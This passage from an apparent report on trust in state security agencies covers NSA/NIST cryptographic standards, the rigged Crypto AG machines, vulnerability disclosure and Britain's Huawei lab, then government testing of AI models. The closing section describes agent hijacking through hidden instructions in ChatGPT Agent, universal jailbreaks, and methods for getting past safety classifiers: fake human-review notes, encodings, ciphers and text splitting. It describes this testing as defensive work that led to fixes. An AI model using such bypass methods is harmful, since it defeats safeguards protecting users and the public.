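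The Review Group worried about the conflict between the two missions, and thought senior managers would notice a successful interception more readily than an attack that never happened. Companies and academics also doubted that the NSA was committed to defence, and the group thought a separate agency would win their trust more easily. It accepted that attackers and defenders learn from each other, and wanted them to keep sharing information after the split.

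Obama did not adopt the proposal. In February 2016 the NSA's director, Admiral Michael Rogers, did nearly the opposite by merging the protective directorate with the one that intercepted communications, as part of a reorganisation called NSA21. He argued that keeping the two separate slowed the agency down, since both needed the same knowledge of networks and foreign hackers. In 2019 the NSA created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave the protective work its own leadership and made it more visible to the public, but left it under the same director as the interception work.

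Rogers's argument about skill is a good one, but it does nothing about the conflict of interest.

Earlier experience only partly supports the Review Group. Kostyuk and Landau credit Brian Snow, technical director of the protective directorate until 2002, with critical support for the open competition that replaced DES. A protective arm with its own senior staff could evidently help NIST. But that directorate still existed when the NSA promoted Dual EC, and Richard George, its technical director until 2011, later defended the generator. A separate directorate had not been enough. A separate agency might have done better, but nobody has tried it.

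### Why the world kept using NIST's standards

Kostyuk and Landau asked why a US agency could keep supplying the world's cryptographic standards after such a failure. They attribute much of this to the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which NIST chose through an open competition in the late 1990s.

By then DES was becoming insecure, and after Clipper few people would have accepted another secret government cipher. NIST invited cryptographers to submit designs and held three public conferences to examine them. Deutsche Telekom's entry was out of contention almost as soon as its designers had presented it, because other cryptographers had found weaknesses in it. Two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, designed the winner, Rijndael. NIST published it as the standard in 2001, and two years later the NSA approved it for protecting classified data.

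A competition gives skilled people a reason to look for flaws, since entrants want to beat their rivals and academics can build a reputation by breaking a candidate. NIST did not need to match the NSA's expertise because the competitors supplied their own. NIST worried that the NSA might warn it of a classified weakness in a design. It would then have had to reject the design without explaining why, which would have looked like favouritism. The problem never came up, so nobody knows how well NIST would have handled it.

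The other reason is that nobody could easily replace NIST. Few foreign governments trust Chinese or Russian standards. European cryptographers told Kostyuk and Landau that Germany, France and Britain had opposed building up a European Union body for the job. US agencies often have to buy products that follow NIST's standards, which creates a large market for those products. One cryptographer explained the attraction of entering a competition: "If NIST chooses my algorithm, then my algorithm is used all over the world."

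So continued use is fairly weak evidence of trust, since people may stay with a standard they doubt if they have no alternative. Their choices are better evidence when they do have one, as they did for elliptic curves. In the 1990s the NSA generated 15 curves, which NIST recommended. The agency put numbers called seeds through a hash function, a step anyone can repeat, but nobody outside the NSA knows how it chose the seeds. Felten pointed out that if one curve in a million had a weakness known only to the NSA, the agency could have found one by trying about a million seeds.

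Nobody has found such a weakness, and Kostyuk and Landau think foul play is extremely unlikely. Google still chose a different curve for web connections, Curve25519, which the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein had proposed in 2005, and much of the industry followed. Distrust was only part of the reason, since Curve25519 was also fast and had ready-made code. The switch showed that NIST could lose users when a good replacement was available.

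### ISO turns down Simon and Speck

The NSA's own designs fared much worse. In 2013 the agency published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small devices with little computing power. From 2014 it sought to add them to a standard published by ISO, the international standards body, and two members of the design team became editors of the draft.

Unlike Skipjack, these ciphers were public from the start, and academics spent years attacking them without breaking the full versions. But the NSA did not publish the usual design rationale, which describes the attacks the designers tried and why they expect the cipher to resist them. When ISO's experts asked for one in 2015, an NSA editor replied that providing it was not the designers' job.

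The agency produced a document in 2017. It put the security margin of every version above 25%, meaning that the best attacks left more than a quarter of the cipher's rounds unbroken. ISO's experts tried to reproduce this from the document's own statements and got lower numbers for most versions. For the version of Simon with 128-bit blocks and 128-bit keys, which has 68 rounds, the calculation runs as follows:

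- A simple statistical attack works on up to 37 rounds.
- Combining many related patterns might extend this by 50%, to 37 × 1.5 = 55.5 rounds.
- An attacker can usually add a round at each end, which makes 57.5.
- The margin is therefore (68 − 57.5) ÷ 68, or about 15%.

The NSA answered that 50% had been a deliberately cautious upper limit and lowered it to 25%, which raises the margin in this example to 29%. The agency cited published research and internal analysis that it did not release. Its representatives also refused to say whether they knew of attacks that academics had not found.

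In the first formal ballot, 15 countries voted for the draft and eight against, just short of the two-thirds that would normally count as consensus. The second vote was 15 to seven, enough to pass, but the objections continued. The third was 14 to eight. At a meeting in Wuhan in April 2018, eight of the 16 countries present voted to cancel the project, four wanted another draft and four abstained. The working group said the vote was not a statement about the ciphers' security.

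Despite the refusal, ISO published separate standards in November 2018 for using the two ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO/IEC confirmed the standard for Simon in 2024.

Countries that relied on NIST's standards were still willing to reject the NSA's ciphers, Simon and Speck. This is hard to explain if trust comes from public attack alone, because both ciphers had been through years of it. In the AES competition, NIST judged other people's designs, and the designers had strong reasons to explain their choices. At ISO, by contrast, the NSA had designed the ciphers, its staff edited the draft, and they would not answer some of the most important questions.

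### The post-quantum competition

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different mathematical problems that should resist such a machine. In 2015, only two years after the Snowden reports, NIST said it would develop post-quantum standards.

Kostyuk and Landau report that NIST received 82 submissions from 25 countries. Others called the process a competition, but NIST avoided the term because its new rules would then have required a single winner whose designers gave up their intellectual property rights. NIST selected four schemes in July 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024. The main standard for exchanging keys, ML-KEM, is based on Kyber, a scheme designed by a largely European team.

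Researchers outside NIST made a big difference to the result. Early in 2022 Ward Beullens, a researcher at IBM, showed how to recover a secret key for the smallest version of Rainbow, one of the finalists, in a weekend on a laptop. That July Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven broke a version of SIKE, another candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had selected SIKE for further study less than a month earlier.

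NIST had not standardised either scheme, so the process worked. But the SIKE break was also a warning, because cryptographers had studied the scheme in public for more than four years before anyone broke it. Openness makes it more likely that someone will find a flaw and be free to report it, but it cannot guarantee that this happens before the scheme is in use.

Outsiders could see less of NIST's dealings with the NSA. In 2022 Bernstein, who had helped design several of the submissions, sued NIST for records of its contacts with the NSA during the process. NIST said its own team made the decisions. Bernstein would not have needed to sue if NIST had adopted Rivest's proposal to put all such communication on the public record.

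Most leading cryptographers took part in the NIST competition, and Preneel told Kostyuk and Landau that NIST was doing a good job in a difficult situation. But in *NSA up to their old tricks*, a mailing-list discussion among people who work on cryptography, Farrell (2025) wrote that he had been amazed that so many academics accepted a NIST competition so soon after Dual EC. Stephen Farrell is a computer scientist at Trinity College Dublin and a former security director at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. His is one opinion, but his IETF colleagues decide how to use what NIST produces.

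### The dispute over using ML-KEM alone

The title of that discussion accused the NSA of "stuffing" the IETF's working groups with supporters of weakened standards. The title referred to an argument over whether the IETF should publish a way to use ML-KEM on its own in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections.

Major browsers already use ML-KEM in a hybrid with Curve25519. The browser and the website agree on one key with each method and combine the two, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods to read the traffic.

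Bernstein and other opponents of the draft argue that nobody should give up this protection while the newer mathematics is still fairly young. If ML-KEM or the software that runs it has a flaw, the older method still stops anyone who lacks a quantum computer. Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE in a hybrid in 2019, so the later break of SIKE did not by itself expose the traffic in that test. The hybrid also makes the public key less than 3% larger, since Curve25519 adds 32 bytes to the 1,184 bytes of the most common version of ML-KEM.

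Supporters reply that one method is simpler than two and leaves less code to get wrong, and that the older method in the hybrid will be worthless once large quantum computers exist. Some customers also want ML-KEM alone. The NSA's rules for national security systems call for the strongest version of ML-KEM and do not require a hybrid, so companies that sell to those customers want a published specification. The draft would make ML-KEM alone an option, but not the recommended one.

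Opponents worry that government purchasing could make the option common practice elsewhere. No public evidence suggests that the NSA knows of a flaw in ML-KEM. The agency's plan to use it for its own systems is mildly reassuring, though George also said the NSA wanted Dual EC for its own use. It is more reassuring that the NSA did not design ML-KEM and that ML-KEM has no secretly generated constants like those in Dual EC.

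For ordinary web traffic, the opponents have the better case, because a hybrid adds little overhead and protects against a mistake nobody has noticed yet. The supporters' case is reasonable for specialised systems whose owners understand the risk.

In spring 2025 the working group's chairs decided there was enough agreement to adopt the draft as a project, and Bernstein appealed. A call in November on whether to publish it brought more objections, and the IETF had not published it as a standard by the end of the year. Both sides wanted to use ML-KEM, so the dispute was not a reason to delay moving to post-quantum standards.

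### Which repairs outsiders could check

Open competitions were the most effective measure because they let people independent of NIST and the NSA look for flaws and publish them. They worked even if the NSA behaved badly. NIST's larger staff of experts helped too, but outsiders have to trust those experts to speak up and managers to listen.

The rules on written submissions and on naming the NSA fall somewhere in between. Outsiders can check the records, but only if both agencies follow the rules, and they can't tell whether a missing record means that no conversation took place or that nobody recorded it. NIST's commitment to reject advice that would weaken a standard may well be sincere, but good intentions did not stop it from approving a trapdoor in 2006.

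None of these reforms let outsiders see what the NSA knew or wanted. The Review Group's plan would have come closest to changing the agency's incentives, but the NSA did the opposite.

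## Secret dealings between agencies and vendors come to light, 2013 to 2021

NIST could win back some trust by letting outsiders attack its candidate standards in public. A company that sells closed products has fewer ways to earn trust, because most customers can't see how it designs them and have to take its word. The CIA owned half or all of one such company, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for 48 years, and the governments that bought the machines did not know. In Britain, by contrast, an intelligence agency openly supervised the inspection of a Chinese company's equipment and published the results, many of them unflattering.

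### The secret owners of Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swedish engineer, made his fortune from a hand-cranked cipher machine that the US Army used in the Second World War. He later moved to Switzerland, where he opened Crypto AG in 1952. American codebreakers could read the messages of most countries that used his older machines, but feared they would not break his new ones.

William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, proposed that Hagelin sell the best machines only to countries the United States approved of. Miller (2020), in *The intelligence coup of the century*, writes that the two men shook hands on the deal at a dinner in Washington in 1951 and that Hagelin kept his side of it from the start. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, a history by two Dutch specialists who advised the journalists on the case, gives a more complicated account, in which American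 officials twice rejected Friedman's proposal, nobody put the agreement in writing, and Hagelin secretly began selling the new machines to countries on the forbidden list in 1957.

In 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, bought the company as equal partners for about $5.75 million. A law firm in Liechtenstein used shell companies and shares that carried no owner's name to hide the sale. Only one member of the new board knew of the CIA's involvement. The Germans withdrew at the end of 1993 because they feared exposure, and the CIA carried on alone until it sold off the company's assets in 2018.

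### How the rigged machines worked

A cipher machine of this kind produces a long stream of key letters and adds one to each letter of the message. The recipient's machine produces the same stream and subtracts it. An eavesdropper can do little to read the message as long as the stream looks random and the machine never uses the same stretch twice.

In the 1960s Crypto needed outside help to move from mechanical to electronic machines. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that an electronic machine could produce a stream of characters that looked random but repeated soon enough for the agency's computers to exploit. The NSA then designed the inner workings of Crypto's first electronic model, the H-460. Miller dates its launch to 1967, while Crypto Museum's *H-460* dates the NSA's design work to 1966 and the launch to 1970.

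The H-460 used shift registers. A shift register is a row of cells that each hold a digit. At each step the digits move along one place, the one at the end drops out, and a combination of the old digits fills the gap. The choice of combination determines how long the stream of digits runs before it repeats. For example, a register with four cells holding ones and zeros runs for 15 steps before repeating if the new digit records whether the sum of the two oldest digits is odd. A circuit with almost the same parts can record whether the sum of all four is odd, but then the register repeats after only five steps.

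Repetition is dangerous because it lets an eavesdropper cancel out the key. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and start again from 0 after 25. Suppose that a machine encrypts two words with the same stretch of key:

| | 1st letter | 2nd letter | 3rd letter | 4th letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word | S (18) | E (4) | N (13) | D (3) |
| Second word | F (5) | O (14) | O (14) | D (3) |
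| Key, the same for both | 7 | 19 | 2 | 11 |
| First word encrypted | 25 | 23 | 15 | 14 |
| Second word encrypted | 12 | 7 | 16 | 14 |
| First minus second | 13 | 16 | 25 | 0 |

The last row doesn't depend on the key. An eavesdropper who guesses that the first word is SEND can subtract the last row from it and get FOOD. A wrong guess would almost always produce gibberish, so a readable word suggests the guess is right. The eavesdropper can then work out the key and use it on other messages. Crypto's machines were far more complicated, but a short repeat weakens any machine that adds a key stream.

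Miller writes that the rigging sometimes cut months of codebreaking to seconds. The NSA still had to intercept the messages, and it did not make the machines reveal their keys. Crypto made at least two versions of each product, a secure one for friendly governments and a weak one for everyone else.

### What customers and staff knew

Crypto sold to more than 120 countries, including Iran, India, Pakistan, several Latin American military governments and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China suspected that it had Western ties and never bought from it. The Americans also spied on NATO members such as Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, which dismayed the Germans. At times, including in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines.

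The United States used the intelligence to follow Iran's leaders during the hostage crisis of 1979 and to help Britain in the Falklands War. Bobby Inman ran the NSA from 1977 to 1981, and in those years he asked American academics to trust the agency with their unpublished papers. He told Miller that he had no qualms about the operation.

Most of Crypto's staff believed they were selling secure equipment. Iran arrested a Crypto salesman, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. He had not known the machines were rigged. Crypto dismissed him soon after his return, and journalists began covering the story.

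The Swiss federal police had received a much better lead in 1977, when Crypto's former head of research told them, through army officers he knew, that German and American intelligence owned the company and had it build weaknesses into machines for export. According to GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, army signals experts wanted to examine a machine that Crypto had sold abroad but did not get one until 1982. A year later they could neither prove nor rule out tampering, although the circuit did not match the user manual.

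The police tried again in 1994 and questioned Bühler and 20 other people connected with the company. Only two of them could describe any alleged tampering, and the rest had heard rumours. The police could trace the company's ownership only as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein. In 1997 they gave Crypto, at its request, a letter summarising their inconclusive investigation.

In December 1995, the *Baltimore Sun* reported that the NSA had rigged Crypto's machines. Crypto denied such allegations and kept selling machines for more than 20 years. Many of its customers lacked the expertise to test the machines themselves and had little to act on beyond an unproven allegation.

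### What the 2020 disclosure and the Swiss inquiry established

In February 2020 *The Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF published the story, based on two internal histories, one by the CIA and one by the BND. Their source allowed them to publish only excerpts. Neither agency would comment, but American and German officials did not dispute that the documents were genuine. Both histories are told from the point of view of the operation's architects and largely leave out whatever Washington learned about atrocities by governments whose messages it was reading.

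The Swiss committee could check much of this. It obtained the full CIA history and judged it authentic, despite its errors about Switzerland. It also demanded intelligence files and heard from 32 current and former officials.

GPDel found that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto and that it exported weak machines. When the police were investigating, the service told them it had no sign that foreign intelligence was behind the company. The service also wanted to read messages encrypted on the weak machines, and in the early 2000s the American agencies agreed to let it have the technical details it needed. GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities therefore shared responsibility for what Crypto did.

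The service's head and one or two colleagues kept this secret from almost everyone in a position to object, and no defence minister learned of it until 2019. In 2017 the head of the successor agency refused to accept a written note on the subject. When parliament's overseers asked about cryptography in 2007 and 2009, officials told them that many manufacturers built in weaknesses for American and allied intelligence, but not that one of the companies was Swiss.

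The inquiry also has gaps. Swiss intelligence had destroyed some of its correspondence with foreign services between 2011 and 2014, and a second, more detailed report of about 90 pages remains secret.

GPDel found no evidence that Crypto sold weak machines to the Swiss government. Swiss specialists could inspect what they bought and influence its design, so cheating them would have been risky. Another Swiss supplier did sell insecure devices to the government and two large companies before officials discovered the problem. According to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translation with commentary, SRF identified the supplier as Omnisec and one of the companies as the bank UBS.

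### Deciding whether to report a flaw

An agency can also harm a company's customers without the company's help, by finding an accidental flaw in its software and keeping quiet. The US government decides what to do with such flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies. It created the process in 2010, but gave no full public account of the rules until November 2017. The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It works as follows:

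1. An agency that learns of a new flaw sends it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. Those with an interest have five business days to agree or object.
3. If they can't agree, the case goes to a board from ten departments and agencies, including the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and the CIA. The board can decide by majority vote, and an agency that loses can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
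4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tries to tell the manufacturer within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reviews it every year.

The agencies consider how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the manufacturer can fix it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence, military operations and police work, and ask whether they could get the same information another way. They also consider how relations with companies and allies would change if people found out that the government had known about the flaw.

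This gives civilian departments a vote, which is better than leaving the decision to the NSA. But the NSA manages the paperwork, and agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can keep a flaw out of the normal process.

Outsiders can't check much of how the government decides which software flaws to disclose. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure doesn't show how serious the other 9% were, or how long the agency had used a flaw before reporting it. The government's first public count, covering 2023, listed 39 disclosures but not the number of flaws it had kept secret. Agencies face the same choice about flaws that AI models find, and there will probably be many more of them.

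### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows' network file and printer sharing. An attacker could take control of a vulnerable computer without a password by sending it a specially formed message. Former officials told *The Washington Post* that the agency had used the tool for more than five years and alerted Microsoft to the flaw only after learning that someone had stolen the tool.

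A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The rest happened within three months in 2017:

- On March 14, Microsoft released a repair for supported versions of Windows.
- On April 14, the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue.
- On May 12, attackers released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread from one computer to the next. It locked each victim's files and demanded $300 or more to unlock them.

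WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. A British researcher, Marcus Hutchins, limited its spread by registering a web address that the program checked before running, which stopped most copies. In England, the National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of 236 health service trusts and estimated that hospitals had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The health department later put the cost to the service at £92 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran into billions of dollars but are much less reliable. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea.

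Users share some of the blame with the NSA, because they had 59 days to install Microsoft's repair and many didn't. But they would have had years if the agency had reported the flaw when it found it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the theft to someone stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The comparison understates the problem, because the unreported flaw also left hospitals' own computers open to attack.

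The White House charter came out six months after WannaCry. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) links it to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers' leaks.

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, defended keeping some software flaws secret. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) quotes him as saying they can help against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked." His argument is reasonable because spies and terrorists use the same software as everyone else, and an agency that reported every flaw would lose much of its ability to watch them. Reporting one flaw also does little for security if attackers have many others.

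The case for keeping a flaw secret depends on nobody else finding it. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 secret flaws and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of such a stockpile in a year. At that rate, a flaw has about a 75% chance (0.943⁵) of staying undiscovered for five years. That looks fairly good for a flaw in an obscure product, but much worse for one in Windows. The calculation also leaves out theft, which is how the Shadow Brokers got EternalBlue.

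### Britain's Huawei laboratory

When British telephone companies began buying network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, officials worried that China could use it for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury. Huawei paid for the laboratory and employed its staff, who held British security clearances and could examine the company's source code.

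This arrangement looked like self-policing, and a parliamentary committee criticised it in 2013. The government responded in 2014 by setting up an oversight board led by a senior official of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Huawei, government departments and British telephone companies also had seats. Every year the accountants Ernst & Young audited whether the laboratory could work independently of Huawei's headquarters, and the board published a report.

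In its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report*, which covered 2014 and 2015, the HCSEC Oversight Board accepted the auditors' view that the laboratory was independent and concluded that it had "sufficiently mitigated" the risks to national security. But three years later, in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, the board could give "only limited assurance", although the laboratory had done all the technical work required of it.

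One reason was that the laboratory could not match the code it inspected to the equipment in use. Telephone exchanges run a file that a program called a compiler produces from source code. If inspectors compile the source code themselves and get exactly the same file, they know they have read the right code. Huawei's process for building its software was so disorderly that inspectors often couldn't reproduce the file. The equipment could therefore contain a flaw, accidental or deliberate, that was missing from the code they had inspected.

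The inspectors also found poor workmanship. The board's *Annual Report 2019* says one product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the OpenSSL library. Some were old versions with publicly known flaws, and an engineer who fixed one copy could easily miss the rest.

Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) notes that the board attributed the faults to bad engineering, not to interference by the Chinese state. This made the criticism more believable, since an accusation of spying would have been politically convenient. Huawei accepted the findings and promised to spend $2 billion on improving its software. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, the auditors still had no major concern about the laboratory's independence the following year, but the board was still unhappy with Huawei's engineering.

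No laboratory could have shown that the equipment contained no backdoor, or guaranteed that Huawei would never send out a harmful update. GCHQ also had a conflict of interest, because flaws found at the Banbury laboratory could help it spy on other countries that used Huawei equipment, and outsiders could not check whether it used them this way.

In July 2020 the British government banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and gave telephone companies until 2027 to remove what they already had. The immediate cause was American sanctions, which forced Huawei to change its chip suppliers and made its future products harder to assess. Ten years of inspection had given ministers good information about Huawei's engineering, but that information was not enough to decide whether to depend on a Chinese supplier.

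### The cost to American companies after 2013

Snowden's disclosures led analysts to predict that American technology companies would lose substantial business abroad. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, forecast that cloud computing companies would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. He assumed they would lose 10% to 20% of the foreign market to competitors. James Staten of the research company Forrester also counted other services and American customers, and thought the loss could reach $180 billion.

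These were forecasts, but people often repeated them later as if they were measured losses. Evidence of actual losses is patchier. Germany's interior ministry ended a contract with Verizon in 2014, citing the disclosures. Boeing lost a Brazilian fighter contract worth about $4.5 billion to Sweden's Saab in December 2013. Unnamed officials attributed the loss to the NSA's spying on Brazil's president, but the government publicly cited price and technology sharing. Cisco's orders from China fell 18% in the quarter after the first disclosures, but its orders from several other developing countries were also falling.

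The cloud industry kept growing fast. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest, rose from $3.1 billion in 2013 to $12.2 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without Snowden's disclosures, but nobody seems to have produced a sound estimate of the difference. Some companies clearly lost contracts because of the disclosures, but the larger forecasts look wrong.

### When customers could believe an agency or a vendor

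Customers had reason to give some weight to GCHQ's findings on Huawei even though they couldn't see the source code. They knew about the agency's role at the time. Huawei and the telephone companies sat on the board and could have objected to a false finding, and the published criticism hurt Huawei, which was paying for the work. GCHQ still had its own interests, but these conditions made a false report harder to get away with.

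The Swiss government was safe from Crypto because it could test the machines and did not need to trust the company. Most of Crypto's other customers had only the assurances of salespeople like Bühler. These salespeople believed what they were saying, but the owners had kept the truth from them, so their sincerity was no evidence that the machines were secure. Even a company's chief engineer may not know enough for an honest assurance to be correct.

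A denial can also do lasting damage when documents later contradict it. RSA's carefully worded statement about its reported NSA contract left customers wondering what it had omitted. Crypto's denials did more harm, including to the company that bought its brand in 2018. That company's chairman, Andreas Linde, said he had known nothing about the CIA and felt betrayed, but the Swiss government still suspended its general export licence. GPDel considered the suspension legally unjustified.

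## Government testing of AI models moves into classified settings, 2023 to May 2026

In Banbury, British officials oversaw the inspection of a company's closed product and reported the findings to the public. Britain set out to do something similar for AI in November 2023, when it launched an AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit. The United States founded a counterpart at about the same time. Both were civilian bodies that defined safety broadly. By May 2026 both worked closely with defence and security agencies, and the American one had agreements that allowed testing in classified environments. Much of what the public knew about the tests came from the companies whose models were tested.

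### Two civilian institutes

According to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results. The new institute would carry out "publicly accountable evaluations" of whether models could help people launch cyberattacks or make weapons, whether they caused social harms such as bias and manipulation, how well their safeguards worked, and whether people could lose control of them.

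The government also said the institute would not regulate companies or decide when they could release a model. Nor would it call any system "safe", because tests can miss what a model can do. Only governments could test for some national security risks, since this takes very sensitive knowledge. That is a good reason for the state to do the testing, but it also meant that a civilian institute would need help from the agencies that held this knowledge.

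After President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST. NIST had more than 120 years of experience in measurement and standards, but it had also approved Dual EC. In 2024 a commenter on an online forum linked Dual EC to AI testing, suggesting that if the NSA were doing something very dangerous with AI, NIST could rig its evaluation criteria so that they didn't get in the way.

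The commenter had no evidence that anyone had done this, and was too confident in calling NIST's part in Dual EC deliberate. But criteria can be skewed. A test of hacking ability has to use particular programs as targets, and leaving out one type of software could make a model look weaker than it is. Outsiders might spot that gap in a public test, but not in a secret one. The commenter wanted international groups to write the criteria, but that might help less than it seems, because ISO also adopted Dual EC.

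The American institute first got formal access to companies' models in August 2024, through agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The companies would provide major new models before and after release, and the institute would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*), so either company could stop cooperating.

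### Security agencies join the tests

In November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members: the Defense Department, including the NSA; the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part.

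Some of these agencies had expertise that was hard to replace. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, so their staff can tell whether a model's answer about such weapons is dangerous or nonsense. The department had already agreed to test advanced models with NIST, according to its *DOE and Commerce Department Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2024).

The task force's members were also supposed to develop new evaluation methods and benchmarks together. This gave the NSA a part in designing tests a year and a half before Executive Order 14409 put its director in charge of the threshold for covered frontier models. The arrangement resembled the working group on cryptography that NIST and the NSA set up in 1989, but it was better in some ways, because the civilian institute chaired the task force, the NSA was one member among many, and the public knew the NSA was a member.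 But NIST's announcement doesn't show which agency worked on which test, so outsiders can't tell what the NSA contributed.

### New names and narrower remits

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The institute gained a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office. It would also work with the defence ministry's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ.

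Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which made societal harms such as bias one of four priorities. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that the government could not ignore risks from the models themselves, as distinct from their misuse, so the institute appears to have kept that part of its original remit.

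Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, told The Independent he was "deeply concerned" about the change. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw the link to the defence laboratory as a sign of a turn towards military use of AI. Kyle described the link more narrowly, as help in assessing what models can do with science that has both civilian and military uses.

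In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the American institute into CAISI. CIO Dive reported his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the new remit still centred on national security. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), CAISI would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and would investigate foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. It stayed within NIST and became the AI industry's main contact in government.

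Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard, saw a move away from long-term risks and public accountability towards innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission was the same under a new name. MacKenzie was right about the testing, which continued and grew, but CAISI told the public little about the results, so Carvao's worry about accountability was justified.

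Senior staff also moved between these bodies and the organisations they dealt with. By early 2026 the British institute's interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer of GCHQ, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute*. Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026) noted that the American institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, went to work for Anthropic, whose models the institute tested. Neither move is improper, and few people have the right skills, but such moves make it a little harder to see the testers as separate from the spy agencies or the companies.

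### What early access produced in 2025

On September 12, 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described flaws that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their systems. These accounts are good evidence that early access can make products safer.

ChatGPT Agent is an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user and can visit websites where the user has logged in. Early access helped CAISI's team understand how the system was built, and the team then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new software flaws but at first thought the product's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker.

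The team then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads so that the agent follows them as if they came from the user. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. If CAISI had stopped after finding the software flaws, it would have underestimated how serious they were.

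UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025. Its staff looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of forbidden requests. They attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and they attacked again. They met OpenAI's staff about once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of flaws. OpenAI fixed some flaws by changing the product's software and others by retraining the classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden content.

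Both government bodies also attacked Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes five examples:

| What the testers did | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
| Added notes falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the text, which got it past early classifiers | Patched the flaw |
| Encoded harmful exchanges in a way the classifiers missed | Redesigned the safeguards to deal with that whole class of attack |
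| Disguised requests with ciphers and substituted characters | Improved the detection of disguised text |
| Broke up harmful text into innocent-looking pieces within a longer passage | Improved the filters |
| Built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one | Was using the result to improve its safeguards |

### Why deeper access made the tests better

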